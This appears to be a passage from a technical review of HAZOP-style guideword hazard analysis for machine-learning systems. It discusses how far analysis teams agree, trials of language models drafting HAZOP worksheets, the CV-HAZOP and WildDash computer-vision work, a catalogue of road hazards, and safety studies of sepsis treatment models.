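Feltoe warns that uncontrolled changes after a HAZOP make the study of those areas meaningless. Process plants often repeat a study about every five years, but a hospital might retrain its model every month and could not spare seven people for 13 hours each time. The team should therefore agree in advance which kinds of retraining the study covers. For example, it might cover a model trained on newer records from the same sources, with the same labelling rules, settings and alert threshold, if the model passes the same tests for each group of patients.

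| Event | Nodes to reopen first | Question for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining outside the agreed limits | Labelling, training, testing, risk score | Which mistakes are new, even if the average has improved? |
| New data source | Collection to delivery, then training | How do its units, timing and gaps differ? |
| New site of use | Collection, risk score, nurse's response | Which patients, equipment or working habits are different? |
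| Incident or near miss | The node where the deviation began and every later node that let it through | Was the deviation on the worksheet, and if not, had the leader struck it out? |

Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, add changed requirements to the events after which a medical device manufacturer must check its safety records. Such a change can make an error more harmful even when the model stays the same. If the hospital starts using low scores to decide who can leave intensive care, a falsely low score could send a very sick patient to a ward with fewer nurses, where previously it would only have delayed a warning.

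### Do different teams find the same hazards?

The best evidence comes from two contractors competing for the same UK defence contract. The contractors used HAZOP, checklists and experience of similar projects to list hazards from the same user requirements. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the two lists, using independent safety auditors to decide which entries matched.

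| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | Found by both | Found in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the assessment | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 |
| At the end | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 |

Halfway through, fewer than half of the identified hazards had been found by both contractors. One had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, neither of which is obscure. By the end, the overlap was about three-quarters. Some of that increase may be due to differences in how the hazards were matched, since a different auditor did the second comparison.

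Caseley and colleagues then estimated how many hazards both contractors had missed, using a method that biologists use to count animals. If the contractors searched independently and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total would be

40 × 41 / 35 ≈ 47.

On that estimate, each contractor found 85% to 88% of the hazards, and both missed only about one. But some hazards are harder to find than others, and if there were another 15 that neither contractor could have imagined, the formula would still give 47.

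The contractors agreed less on how serious the hazards were. They gave the same severity to 23 of the 35 hazards they shared. For two hazards, one contractor chose "negligible" and the other "catastrophic". Differences between the designs explained some of the disagreement, such as one contractor's use of more toxic materials.

Caseley and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Suokas. Analysts using HAZOP agreed on every hazard in only one of three experiments, and agreement fell as low as 50% when Suokas also counted the deviations and conditions behind the hazards. HAZOP identified 71% of the hazards that appeared in accident reports. In one case, the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards.

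Teams can identify different hazards even when the plants are nominally identical. In *PHAs at Identical Plants*, Schmidt and Herbig (2019) compared studies of two processes that each ran at several sites. A hazard was as likely to appear in only one site's study as in every site's study.

There is less evidence on what makes a study good. Feltoe's advice on leaders and tiredness is plausible, but he didn't measure the effect of either. *Ensuring HAZOP Quality* says the industry has put too little effort into defining a good study. It cites US Minerals Management Service data in which hazard identification contributed to 13% of 1,443 incidents. The data show that the problem matters, but not how many of those incidents a better HAZOP would have prevented.

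There is even less evidence for learning systems. Nine experts took part in a computer-vision study, but each robot study relied mainly on one analyst. Nobody appears to have given two teams the same learning system and compared their worksheets. The hospital could try this by having two groups of three study the labelling node separately for an hour. If their lists barely overlap, the full team should expect to find more problems.

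### Language models as assistants

Researchers have tried to automate HAZOP for more than 30 years. Elhosary and Moselhi explain that earlier expert systems gave consistent answers but lacked common sense and handled unusual situations badly. Large language models can work from an ordinary written description and have been trained on a great deal of text about how things fail. However, much of the research on using them for hazard analysis concerns methods other than HAZOP. Gangopadhyay and colleagues sort 90 papers on language models in safety engineering into six categories, none of which is HAZOP.

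In an early experiment with STPA, Diemert and Weber (*Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, 2023) described three versions of a water heater to ChatGPT, as of January 2023, and asked it 78 questions about whether a control action could make the water dangerously hot. Of the answers, 64% contained something correct and useful, and 59% contained something incorrect. The incorrect share of the text rose from 11% for the simplest heater to 36% for the most complex. In one answer, ChatGPT made the plausible but false claim that the valve letting water into the tank does not affect the temperature of the water leaving it, even though incoming cold water cools the tank.

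In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, the same plant drawing and prompt. They then compared the models' HAZOP worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. An invalid scenario can still score high on similarity, because a row that wrongly blames a closed valve for too much flow can closely resemble a correct row about too little. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, where a human team might have changed the equipment.

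Other trials of HAZOP had similar results but report fewer figures. *AI's Journey to Becoming the Best Process Safety Engineer in the Room*, in The Chemical Engineer, describes how the developers of HAZOP.AI greatly improved its results in a week by rewriting their instructions, but could not stop it from occasionally proposing failures that were not credible. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) had system experts review a model's analysis of a portable water production system, and see a role for such models in the early stages of hazard identification.

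The problem persists with newer models, at least in a related method. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on automotive hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), in which engineers describe a dangerous event and rate its risk. The benchmark has 3,000 cases from industrial workshops, all about a car that produces unintended drive force. The models had to describe the event and who was at risk, then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how easily people could avoid it. Those ratings determine the car's required safety level.

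The models nearly always identified who was at risk. They did much worse at describing how the event would unfold, with a best score of 0.2 out of 1 for agreement with the experts. They often left out details such as a bend or a slippery road. In one printed example, the experts' answer mentions a downhill road that the scenario does not, so the scoring may be a little harsh. The best score for rating the safety level was 0.261 out of 1, on a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. When asked to reason step by step, the models made one dangerous mistake more often. They rated 41.0% of safety-relevant cases as needing no special safety level, up from 14.9%.

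A standard HAZOP doesn't need those ratings, so SAFARI is most relevant to the consequences column. A model can generate a description of a likely accident in seconds but may omit the circumstance that makes it likely.

The main reasons to use a language model are breadth and speed. The cheapest model that Lee and colleagues tested cost about one US cent per worksheet, and fatigue does not affect its output on the last guidewords. Even poor answers can help. Diemert and Weber found that checking ChatGPT's reasoning prompted them to think critically and sometimes led them to insights missing from its answer.

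A model's draft takes work to check. If it contained one scenario for each of the hospital's 154 cells and 37% were valid, the team would have 57 useful rows and 97 to find and reject. The team may also stop looking for hazards that the draft omits. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that a draft narrows engineers' idea of what counts as a hazard, draws their effort into checking, and makes them doubt any hazard that the model left out. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also cut the time for the study. Siddique estimates that engineers who start from a draft spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking it, which would leave the hospital's team only four or five of its 13 hours for its own ideas. That figure is a guess, and the paper doesn't test its theory on safety teams. It does cite a field experiment in which AI assistance lowered consultants' performance by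 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

The order of work therefore matters. Under Siddique's theory, it is better for the team and the model to work separately and then merge their results, or for the team to finish first and then ask the model what is missing. The second option fits easily into a HAZOP. When the hospital's team has run out of ideas on a node, the recorder can show it the model's extra rows, and the team can accept those whose cause someone can explain. By then the labeller will have mentioned the planned moves to intensive care, which no language model could have known about.

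*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes an STPA tool with some useful controls. The tool creates an entry for every combination of control action and error type, and the model must either fill it in or explain why it does not apply. This prevents the model from skipping tedious entries unnoticed. The tool also logs each request and the version of the model that answered it. A HAZOP recorder should do the same, and mark which rows came from the model, so that anyone who later finds a false row can check the others from the same source.

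## Computer vision and driving perception

Nine experts spent a year on a HAZOP of computer vision, the field concerned with extracting information from images, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger of the Austrian Institute of Technology. The hospital's workshop, by comparison, would last a few days. The experts produced CV-HAZOP, a public list of more than 900 conditions that can make an image hard for software to interpret. They studied light, scenes and cameras rather than any one model, so that the list would apply to many vision systems.

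Testers mainly use the list to check test data. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues explain in *CV-HAZOP* (2015) that algorithms with high benchmark scores often perform poorly in the real world, yet researchers rarely check the benchmarks themselves. Nobody can test every image, because even at 640 × 480 pixels, with 256 shades of grey per pixel, there are about 10^739,811 possible images. Testers therefore have to group images by what makes them difficult and try some from each group. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger describe the aim as choosing the right 100 km of driving instead of covering a million km.

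### From the light source to the algorithm

A HAZOP needs a drawing of the system. Zendel and colleagues drew the path that information takes, because a drawing of one algorithm would have tied the study to that algorithm. Each step on the path can lose or distort information. Light leaves a source and travels through a medium, such as clear air or fog. It reaches an object, which reflects some of it, perhaps towards another object. Some of the light enters the camera, which turns it into digital data, and an algorithm extracts information from the data.

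They call anything that causes such a loss a *visual hazard*. The term is looser than the usual meaning of "hazard", which is a system state that can lead to harm. For example, glare is a visual hazard even if the camera only counts museum visitors.

The path has seven nodes. The examples for the medium and the algorithm are illustrative, and the others come from the study.

| Node | What it covers | Example of a deviation |
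|---|---|---|
| Light source | Lamps, the sun | MORE INTENSITY: a light is stronger than expected |
| Medium | Whatever the light passes through | MORE PARTICLES: fog is thicker than expected |
| Object | One object on its own | AS WELL AS, for reflectance: a surface is partly shiny and partly dull |
| Objects | Several objects together | CLOSE, for reflectance: a mirror-like object is nearer than expected |
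| Camera optics | Lens and moving parts | WHERE ELSE, for the aperture: reflections inside the lens put the aperture's outline in the picture |
| Camera electronics | Sensor and first processing steps | LESS EXPOSURE: the exposure is shorter than expected |
| Algorithm | The program that interprets the data | LESS PRECISION: rounding removes small differences in brightness |

The nodes have 52 parameters in total. The medium has five: transparency, spectrum (which colours it absorbs), texture (such as ripples on water), wave properties (such as polarisation) and particles.

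The experts kept the seven basic guidewords and added ten for space and time, counting pairs such as EARLY/LATE as one.

| Group | Guidewords | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | NO, MORE, LESS, AS WELL AS, PART OF, REVERSE, OTHER THAN | PART OF: one object hides part of another |
| Space | WHERE ELSE, SPATIAL PERIODIC, SPATIAL APERIODIC, CLOSE/REMOTE, IN FRONT OF/BEHIND | REMOTE: distant objects look too small |
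| Time | EARLY/LATE, BEFORE/AFTER, FASTER/SLOWER, TEMPORAL PERIODIC, TEMPORAL APERIODIC | TEMPORAL PERIODIC: a lamp flickers 50 times a second |

This gives 52 × 17 = 884 pairs. Several people worked through each pair separately, and at least three of the paper's four authors covered every node. They looked for a meaning for each pair, then for its direct consequences and the visual hazards that could follow. They compared and discussed their results, and kept a pair if any of them had found a meaning for it. Some pairs had no meaning, such as closeness applied to camera electronics. Others had several, so the 884 pairs produced 947 entries.

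Using several people makes it less likely that one person's blind spot will remove a pair. But the paper does not report how often the contributors agreed, which would have shown how much the list depends on who took part.

The method also applies the idea of design intent loosely, because streets were not designed to be viewed by cameras. The entries therefore describe departures from what is "expected", and a team using the list has to decide how much light, fog or glare its own system should handle.

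### Two entries, from guideword to picture

*Stereo vision* measures distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears at clearly different positions in the two pictures, while a distant one appears at almost the same position. The difference in pixels is called the *disparity*, and the distance follows from it:

distance = focal length × separation of the cameras / disparity

Suppose the cameras are half a metre apart and have a focal length of 700 pixels. An object with a disparity of 35 pixels is 700 × 0.5 / 35 = 10 metres away. To find the disparity, a typical algorithm takes a small patch of the left picture and searches for the same patch in the right one.

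Two entries from the list describe ways in which that search can fail. The pictures in the last row are illustrative.

| | First entry | Second entry |
|---|---|---|
| Node and parameter | Object, texture | Objects, positions |
| Guideword | NO | SPATIAL PERIODIC |
| Meaning | The object has no texture | The objects stand at regular intervals |
| Consequence | The object looks uniform | Similar objects form a regular pattern in the picture |
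| Visual hazard | The algorithm can't find reliable matches | The algorithm confuses one object with another |
| Picture | A white wall | A row of identical railings |

Every patch of the white wall looks like its neighbours, so tiny variations in the camera's signal determine which one matches best. If the wall is 10 metres away but the algorithm selects a disparity of 25 pixels, it calculates a distance of 14 metres.

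The railings have plenty of detail, but it repeats. If they are also 10 metres away and appear 20 pixels apart, a patch that matches correctly at 35 pixels will match almost as well at 15 and 55, which correspond to distances of about 23 metres and 6 metres. This mistake may be harder to notice than errors on the wall, which tend to be scattered and which a program can often recognise as noise. The whole fence can shift by one railing and still look like a solid, believable surface.

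Neither case involves a broken component. A team that studied only the camera and the program for faults could easily have missed both.

### Checking test data against the list

To use the list, a team first states what its software should do and in which conditions. It then strikes out the entries that do not apply, rewrites vague ones to fit its task, and searches its test images for an example of each remaining entry. If an entry has no matching image, the team still needs to create that test.

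Six experts tried this for stereo vision indoors and on roads, including in snow, fog and rain. They judged 552 of the 947 entries irrelevant and could not assess another 106 from the pictures alone. They looked for the remaining 289 in three widely used datasets, two from Middlebury that show indoor scenes and KITTI, which shows roads.

| Dataset | Pairs of pictures | Pairs with a marked hazard | Different hazards found | Share of the 289 |
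|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 26% |

The three datasets covered 34, 57 and 76 of the 289 hazards, so together they covered at most 167, assuming no hazard appeared in more than one. At least 122 hazards, or 42%, were missing from all three. The missing hazards included many effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor. Most of those present involved too much or too little light, little texture or one object hiding another.

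A dataset's size was a poor guide to how many hazards it covered. Middlebury 2014 has about an eighth as many image pairs as KITTI but three-quarters as many hazards.

These counts depend on the experts who searched the pictures. They divided the hazards among themselves, so if one overlooked a faint reflection, the gap in the data would seem larger than it was. They also needed to mark only one example of each hazard per dataset, so the number of affected pictures is a minimum.

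### Performance in the hazardous regions

The experts outlined the hazards they found, producing 236 regions. Zendel and colleagues then ran six stereo algorithms on the datasets and counted a pixel as wrong if its disparity was missing or off by more than two pixels. At 10 metres, a two-pixel error would change the estimated distance by roughly 60 centimetres.

The following table shows the error rate inside the outlines divided by the error rate for whole pictures. A value of 2 means the error rate is twice as high inside the outlines.

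| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| SGBM | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| Cross-scale aggregation | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

All 18 values are above 1. Zendel and colleagues also placed boxes of the same size at random positions to check whether small regions are just harder to measure. The error rates there were close to those for whole pictures. A later significance test supported the overall pattern, but the results for cross-scale aggregation alone were not significant.

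The KITTI figures are the least reliable because the dataset's makers measured the true distances with a laser scanner, which has trouble with many of the same things as a camera, including reflections, transparent objects and very dark surfaces. The scanner supplied a distance for 46% of pixels overall but only 37% of those inside the outlines. The comparison excluded pixels without a true distance, so it probably left out some of the hardest spots. A team that checks a detector against a second sensor could have the same problem.

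A more serious weakness is that the people who drew the outlines already knew what makes stereo vision difficult. If they had outlined whatever looked hard, without a list, the algorithms might have done just as badly in those areas. The comparison therefore supports the experts' judgement more than the guidewords.

A follow-up paper, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel et al., 2017), tailored the checklist to stereo vision, applied it to Middlebury, KITTI and three other datasets, and tested nine algorithms. Images with hazards again tended to be harder for the algorithms. The paper also lists test cases missing from these datasets, for use in planning new ones.

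### WildDash

None of the six algorithms in the 2015 test was a neural network. In 2018, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues used the list to build *WildDash*, a dataset of driving scenes. They used it to test networks on *semantic segmentation*, which assigns every pixel to a class such as road, person or sky.

The list had grown to more than 1,000 entries by then. The researchers removed most of those about time, because the networks would see one picture at a time, and rewrote the relevant ones for driving. They could not find enough pictures to test each entry separately. They also often could not identify a single cause, since blur, for example, can come from movement or poor focus. They therefore merged the entries into ten groups.

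They then searched dashcam videos from around the world for suitable frames and rated each group in each frame as "none", "low" or "high". The hidden test set has 141 ordinary frames and 15 *negative* frames that are outside the network's task, such as an aquarium or a white wall. A good system should detect that it can't interpret the negative frames properly.

The networks did much worse on WildDash than on familiar data. One network, trained on the Cityscapes dataset of Central European streets, scored 63.8 out of 100 on Cityscapes and 15.4 on WildDash. The score is the average intersection over union across all classes. The best of the three networks, trained on the more varied Mapillary Vistas dataset, scored 52.3 on Mapillary and 29.8 on WildDash.

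The researchers can also use the ratings to calculate a separate result for each group of hazards. They generally compare the better of the "none" and "low" scores with the worse of the "low" and "high" scores. For example, the best network scored 32.2 in frames without overexposure and 17.0 in badly overexposed frames, a loss of 1 − 17.0/32.2 = 47%.

Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the exercise with WildDash 2, which has 5,032 frames drawn from videos from more than 150 countries. The task was harder because the network also had to separate individual people and vehicles. They tested one network before and after extra training that included WildDash 2 frames. In the table, "n.s." means not statistically significant at the 5% level. The 2018 study did not test for significance.

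| Hazard group | Loss in 2018 | Loss in 2022 | Loss in 2022 after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overexposure | 47% | 16% | 7% (n.s.) |
| Underexposure | 34% | 28% | 11% |
| Car's own bonnet in view | 32% | 9% (n.s.) | 6% |
| Covered or altered road surface | 17% | 47% | 21% |
| Lens distortion | 15% | 0% (n.s.) | 0% (n.s.) |
| Dirt, drops or reflections on the windscreen | 12% | 29% | 26% |
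| Unusual vehicles or clothing | 9% | 12% (n.s.) | 6% (n.s.) |
| Blur | 8% | 23% | 16% (n.s.) |
| Objects partly hidden | 5% | 3% | 3% (n.s.) |
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 3% | 30% | 15% (n.s.) |

The order changed considerably between the two studies. Some of that must be due to the small 2018 test set, which had 141 frames to cover three levels of severity for every group. That year, the network scored slightly higher on very blurred frames than on sharp ones, although the paper lists blur as a high-impact hazard. The two studies also used different scores. Even so, a hazard that barely affected one network may still harm the next.

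A result of 0% can also mislead. Only about five frames in WildDash 2 have severe lens distortion and about 25 show very unusual vehicles or clothing, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Extra training reduced most of the losses and raised the network's overall score on WildDash 2 from 37.6 to 42.2, but lowered its score on Mapillary by one point. Of the five losses that had been above 20%, the one for dirty or reflective windscreens shrank least, from 29% to 26%. A wiper or a second sensor might help more with that hazard than more training images, because training cannot restore what the dirt hides.

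It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the original list. Zendel and colleagues promised to maintain it and invited public contributions. The list grew, and the version that Carter and colleagues used in 2023 had 1,469 entries, but the published work moved on to datasets. The thesis *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) collects four papers that lead from the list to WildDash 2, and the WildDash site offers 4,256 public frames from that dataset. A team that adopts the list should keep a dated copy and be ready to extend it without outside help.

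### A catalogue of road hazards

A car can be in danger even when its vision network labels the image well. A fallen power line may be in sharp focus and good light, so that nothing on the CV-HAZOP list applies, but the driving system must also treat it as something not to drive over. *Systematizing the Unusual* (Czarnecki, 2026) mentions robotaxis that drove over downed power lines and a fire hose in use.

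Czarnecki's method, GOBI, applies guidewords to everything a car might meet. It starts from an *ontology*, an organised vocabulary of roads, vehicles, people, animals, weather and nearby buildings. The analyst combines each item with adjectives such as UNSECURED, MISLEADING, OVERSIZE or EXPLODING, and discards the combinations that make no sense. The method uses no parameters, and the intent is normal road conditions. The published list has 98 guidewords, compared with the seven basic ones in the IEC standard.

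The pairing of EXPLODING with "manhole" belongs in the analysis, even if it sounds implausible, because manholes do explode. The New York City Fire Department sent crews to manhole explosions nearly 4,000 times between 2009 and 2018, or about once a day. Gas from sewers, leaking pipes or smouldering cables collects underground and ignites. The blast can overturn a car or push the cover through its floor, and the cover may fly tens of metres into the air before landing on other traffic. Smoke sometimes comes out of the vents for minutes beforehand, so the analysis gives developers a specific task, which is to build a system that recognises the smoke and keeps the car away.

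After analysing a condition, Czarnecki searches for public recordings of it from dashcams, doorbells, phones and other cameras, and checks that they are genuine. The recordings often show something else missing from the catalogue. He adds it, sometimes with a new guideword, and revises earlier entries to match.

The catalogue now has at least 347 conditions, illustrated by 893 videos and 344 images. About 100 of them came from the first pass with guidewords, for which he also used the language models GPT-4 and GPT-5. The other 70% or so came from searching for and studying recordings.

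This is the paper's most informative result for planning a HAZOP because it shows roughly how much a guideword pass can miss. ILLEGAL, applied to a car, should make an analyst think of dangerous manoeuvres, but the analyst still has to think of each of the dozens in the catalogue. The comparison is slightly unfair to the guidewords because some of the 98 were added to the list only after a recording suggested them. An analyst who started with the finished list might find more.

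Recordings also show how hazards combine. In one video from Ontario, a truck's tyre bursts, dust hides the road, parts come off, and the truck crosses the central barrier into oncoming traffic. Czarnecki's notes list 11 hazardous conditions in less than four seconds. A worksheet with a separate row for each condition would not show that a car has to deal with all of them at once. Kramer and colleagues (2020) combine guideword analysis with driving scenarios and fault trees, which suits such cases because a scenario can describe the order of events and a fault tree can show which combinations lead to a crash.

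A fault tree also requires the frequency of each event, which the recordings cannot provide. People upload videos of striking events. Czarnecki easily found videos of people riding on the outside of cars, but had difficulty finding any of an earthquake felt on a bridge. Most of the material comes from the United States and Canada, while in parts of South-East Asia and Africa people often ride on top of vans. Many rare conditions have no statistics, and Czarnecki leaves ranking them by risk for future work.

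He also did not test any driving system on the catalogue. He expects many of the conditions to be difficult for current robotaxis, which seems likely given the incidents with power lines and hoses. To decide which conditions a car must handle, he proposes comparing it with a skilled, alert and sober human driver. If such a driver could reasonably foresee the condition and cope with it, the car should do at least as well.

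### Can people list what networks find hard?

Both CV-HAZOP and GOBI name conditions in the world without referring to any particular algorithm, so the names remain useful when the algorithm changes. The experts wrote the first version of CV-HAZOP before 2016 and tested it on hand-written stereo programs. In 2022, seven of the ten groups derived from it still caused significant losses in a neural network that did a different job. A test set made from one model's past mistakes could become outdated as soon as developers retrain the model.

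The disadvantage of lists written by people is that they may miss things that no person would find difficult but that make a network fail. When Zendel, Honauer and colleagues turned a street scene upside down, their best network's output for the area at the top of the picture was split between "road" and "sky", because it had partly learned to label things by their position. CV-HAZOP follows light from its source to the algorithm, so it does not cover the training data from which the network learned this.

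Zendel and colleagues cite older evidence of the same kind, an experiment in which Torralba and Efros trained classifiers to recognise which dataset a picture came from. If a classifier can do that, a network can come to depend on features of its training set that nobody thought to put on a checklist.

The WildDash scores suggest, but do not prove, that such features matter. The best 2018 network scored 52.3 on Mapillary. For each of the ten hazards, it scored no more than 32.9 on the WildDash frames without that hazard, so no single hazard explains the gap. A frame without overexposure may still be blurred or foggy, so combinations of the listed hazards could be responsible. Unfamiliar countries, cameras or road layouts could also be responsible.

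The experts did identify some difficulties that human drivers don't have. Their list included the car's own bonnet, which would not confuse any driver, and frames in which it was clearly visible had much lower scores in 2018. They also chose the upside-down picture themselves, though applying REVERSE to the camera's position could have suggested it. People who have watched vision software fail can list some of its peculiar weaknesses that a team of only drivers and safety engineers would probably miss.

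A team can also use the list to find hazards that are missing from it. Suppose a carmaker tags its test frames with the ten hazard groups, and its detector misses 1,000 pedestrians, 600 of them in frames with at least one severe hazard. If those frames also contain 60% of all the pedestrians in the test set, the detector misses people just as often in the other frames, so the hazards have made no difference overall. The developers should then check the other 400 misses for a shared feature, such as a country, a type of camera or a position near the edge of the frame, and add it to the list before the next test.

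## Decision-support tools

A decision-support tool passes its output to a person, such as a doctor choosing a dose, rather than to a planning program, as a car's vision network does. The doctor may follow the advice, reject it, misread it or never see it, so a team has to study what happens between the model's output and the patient.

### Three nodes after the model

The workshop at the fictional hospital treated the nurse's response to the risk score as a single node. The response involves three steps that can fail in different ways, so a fuller study would give each its own node.

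| Node | Design intent | Example of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Display | Show the right patient's score where the nurse will see it in time | NO: the alert appears on a screen that nobody is watching |
| Reader's decision | Act on sound advice and reject unsound advice | OTHER THAN: the nurse reads a 30% risk of deterioration as "probably fine" |
| Action taken | A doctor examines the patient within 30 minutes | LATE: the only doctor on duty is in surgery |

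The intent of the decision is the hardest to define. The model is sometimes wrong and the nurse is there partly to catch its mistakes, so "the nurse follows the advice" would be a poor intent. Following advice and rejecting it can both be deviations. The team therefore has to ask how she could tell good advice from bad. If the screen shows only a score, she must rely on what she knows about the patient.

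*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a death that shows why the display needs its own node. The tool issued several red alerts recommending that staff reassess a patient's breathing and give oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because at that early stage the alerts were not reliably visible and the system did not yet track acknowledgements. Without a record of this, investigators can't tell NO at the display from NO at the decision. A useful action would be to log when each alert appears and when someone opens it.

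### SHARD on a sepsis model

The most detailed guideword study of medical advice from a learned model is *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021). In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and *vasopressors*, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the best doses are uncertain. The model uses reinforcement learning to recommend doses of both. To analyse it, Jia, Lawton and colleagues used SHARD, which they describe as a variant of HAZOP, with the guideword INCORRECT in place of VALUE.

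The analysis began with a diagram of the clinical workflow. The doctor records the doses she would give, sees the model's recommendation, and then makes the final decision. A nurse gives the drugs. Most advisory systems show their recommendation before the doctor has recorded a choice. Asking for her choice first would let researchers measure how much the model influences her.

Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers applied the guidewords to the delivery of vasopressors. They identified six hazards.

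| Guideword | Hazard |
|---|---|
| OMISSION | The patient receives no vasopressor |
| COMMISSION | The patient receives an unnecessary vasopressor |
| INCORRECT | The patient receives the wrong vasopressor |
| INCORRECT | The patient receives the wrong dose |
| INCORRECT | The dose changes suddenly from one administration to the next |
| LATE | The patient receives the vasopressor after a delay |

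The team left out the guideword EARLY because researchers are still investigating whether earlier treatment is better, so nobody can yet say what would count as too early.

The team worked backwards through the workflow from the sudden change of dose and listed 19 possible causes. Six, such as a kinked line or a calculation error, arise when the nurse gives the drug. Three arise in the doctor's decision, including *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Five come from the model's design and training, and five from its input data, such as another patient's test results. A study that stopped at the model's output would have missed most or all of the nine causes in the doctor's and nurse's steps.

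The analysis led to a requirement that sudden changes in the recommended dose should be "close to clinician practice". Jia and colleagues checked this on the records of 2,160 patients, counting those whose dose jumped at least once by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute. Clinicians had made such a jump for 3% of the patients, but the original model recommended one for 35%. The researchers then gave the model the change from the previous dose as an extra input and penalised large jumps during training, after which the figure fell to 8%.

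This is good evidence that guidewords can improve a model. The team had also matched the original model to more detailed requirements for its inputs, training data and reward. It might have passed a check on paper, but measuring the hazard itself exposed the problem.

The result offers only limited reassurance, however. The modified model still recommended large jumps for almost three times as many patients as the clinicians did, and the requirement doesn't define "close". The measure is also coarse. The model chooses among five dose levels with typical values of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786, so only a jump between the lowest and highest levels exceeds 0.75. A rise from 0.04 to 0.786 is almost twentyfold but counts as small or medium. The researchers used past records, so no patient received the model's doses.

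### Hazards chosen by experts

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) studied the AI Clinician, another reinforcement-learning model for sepsis. They followed the AMLAS guidance and used expert opinion and published research to define four dangerous situations, based on giving too much or too little of either treatment. The guidewords MORE and LESS could have led to the same list, but the main paper does not describe a HAZOP or any use of guidewords.

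| Situation | Times it arose | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure; no vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| High blood pressure; maximum vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins; no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure, but signs of too much fluid; maximum fluid | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

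Across 984,269 decision points, clinicians made 21,489 unsafe decisions by these definitions, and the original AI Clinician recommended 20,079. Retraining it with a penalty for each of the four situations reduced its number to 18,929, 12% fewer than the clinicians made.

These counts come from the training data, and the retrained model had been penalised for making the decisions being counted. They therefore show that the model partly learned the new rules, but not that patients would be safer. Some of the "unsafe" decisions were also probably not mistakes. The first situation accounts for almost three-quarters of the clinicians' total, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the data probably includes some dying patients whose low blood pressure doctors deliberately left untreated.

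The two sepsis studies complement each other. The four situations relate the dose to the patient's condition, so a program can count them, while "wrong dose" in the SHARD list does not specify which doses are wrong. But none of the four covers a delay or a sudden change between doses, both of which the guidewords helped to find, so a model could avoid all four and still recommend a dangerous jump in dose.

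### The doctor as a safeguard

In a worksheet for an advice tool, the obvious safeguard is that the doctor will notice bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested this safeguard with 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward, using a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients and received advice that appeared to come from an AI system. The researchers had written the advice and made a third of it dangerous.

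The doctors said whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. They stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. The 92% reported for unsafe recommendations in the study's abstract includes cases in which the doctor asked for senior help.

Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 10 are unsafe. At the measured rates, doctors would stop about eight of the unsafe ones, but they would also stop 287 of the 990 safe ones and lose much of the benefit of the good advice.

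Doctors on a real ward might catch fewer unsafe doses. The participants had no time limit, the unsafe doses were extreme, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet evaluated the tool prospectively. One case in three contained bad advice, which also gave them reason to stay alert. A team that lists the doctor as a safeguard should use a figure lower than 83%.

Explanations may help less than designers hope. One safeguard in the SHARD study is information about which patient measurements influence the model. In the simulation, the researchers tracked the eye movements of 19 doctors, who looked at unsafe advice 37% more often than at safe advice. When the advice was unsafe, the doctors did not pay more attention to the explanations or look back more at the patient's chart and monitor. A team should therefore test whether readers use an explanation before counting it as a safeguard.

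### Guidewords elsewhere in the chain

Few published studies apply guidewords to machine-learning decision support, and they cover different parts of the system. In *The Impact of Training Data Shortfalls on Safety*, Ryan Conmy, Ozturk and colleagues (2023) applied HAZOP guidewords to the training data for a tool that predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes is at high risk of hypertension (high blood pressure). A false alarm could lead to unnecessary medication, and a missed case could lead to a stroke or heart attack. The researchers preferred the HAZOP guidewords to SHARD's because they were interested in quantities of data.

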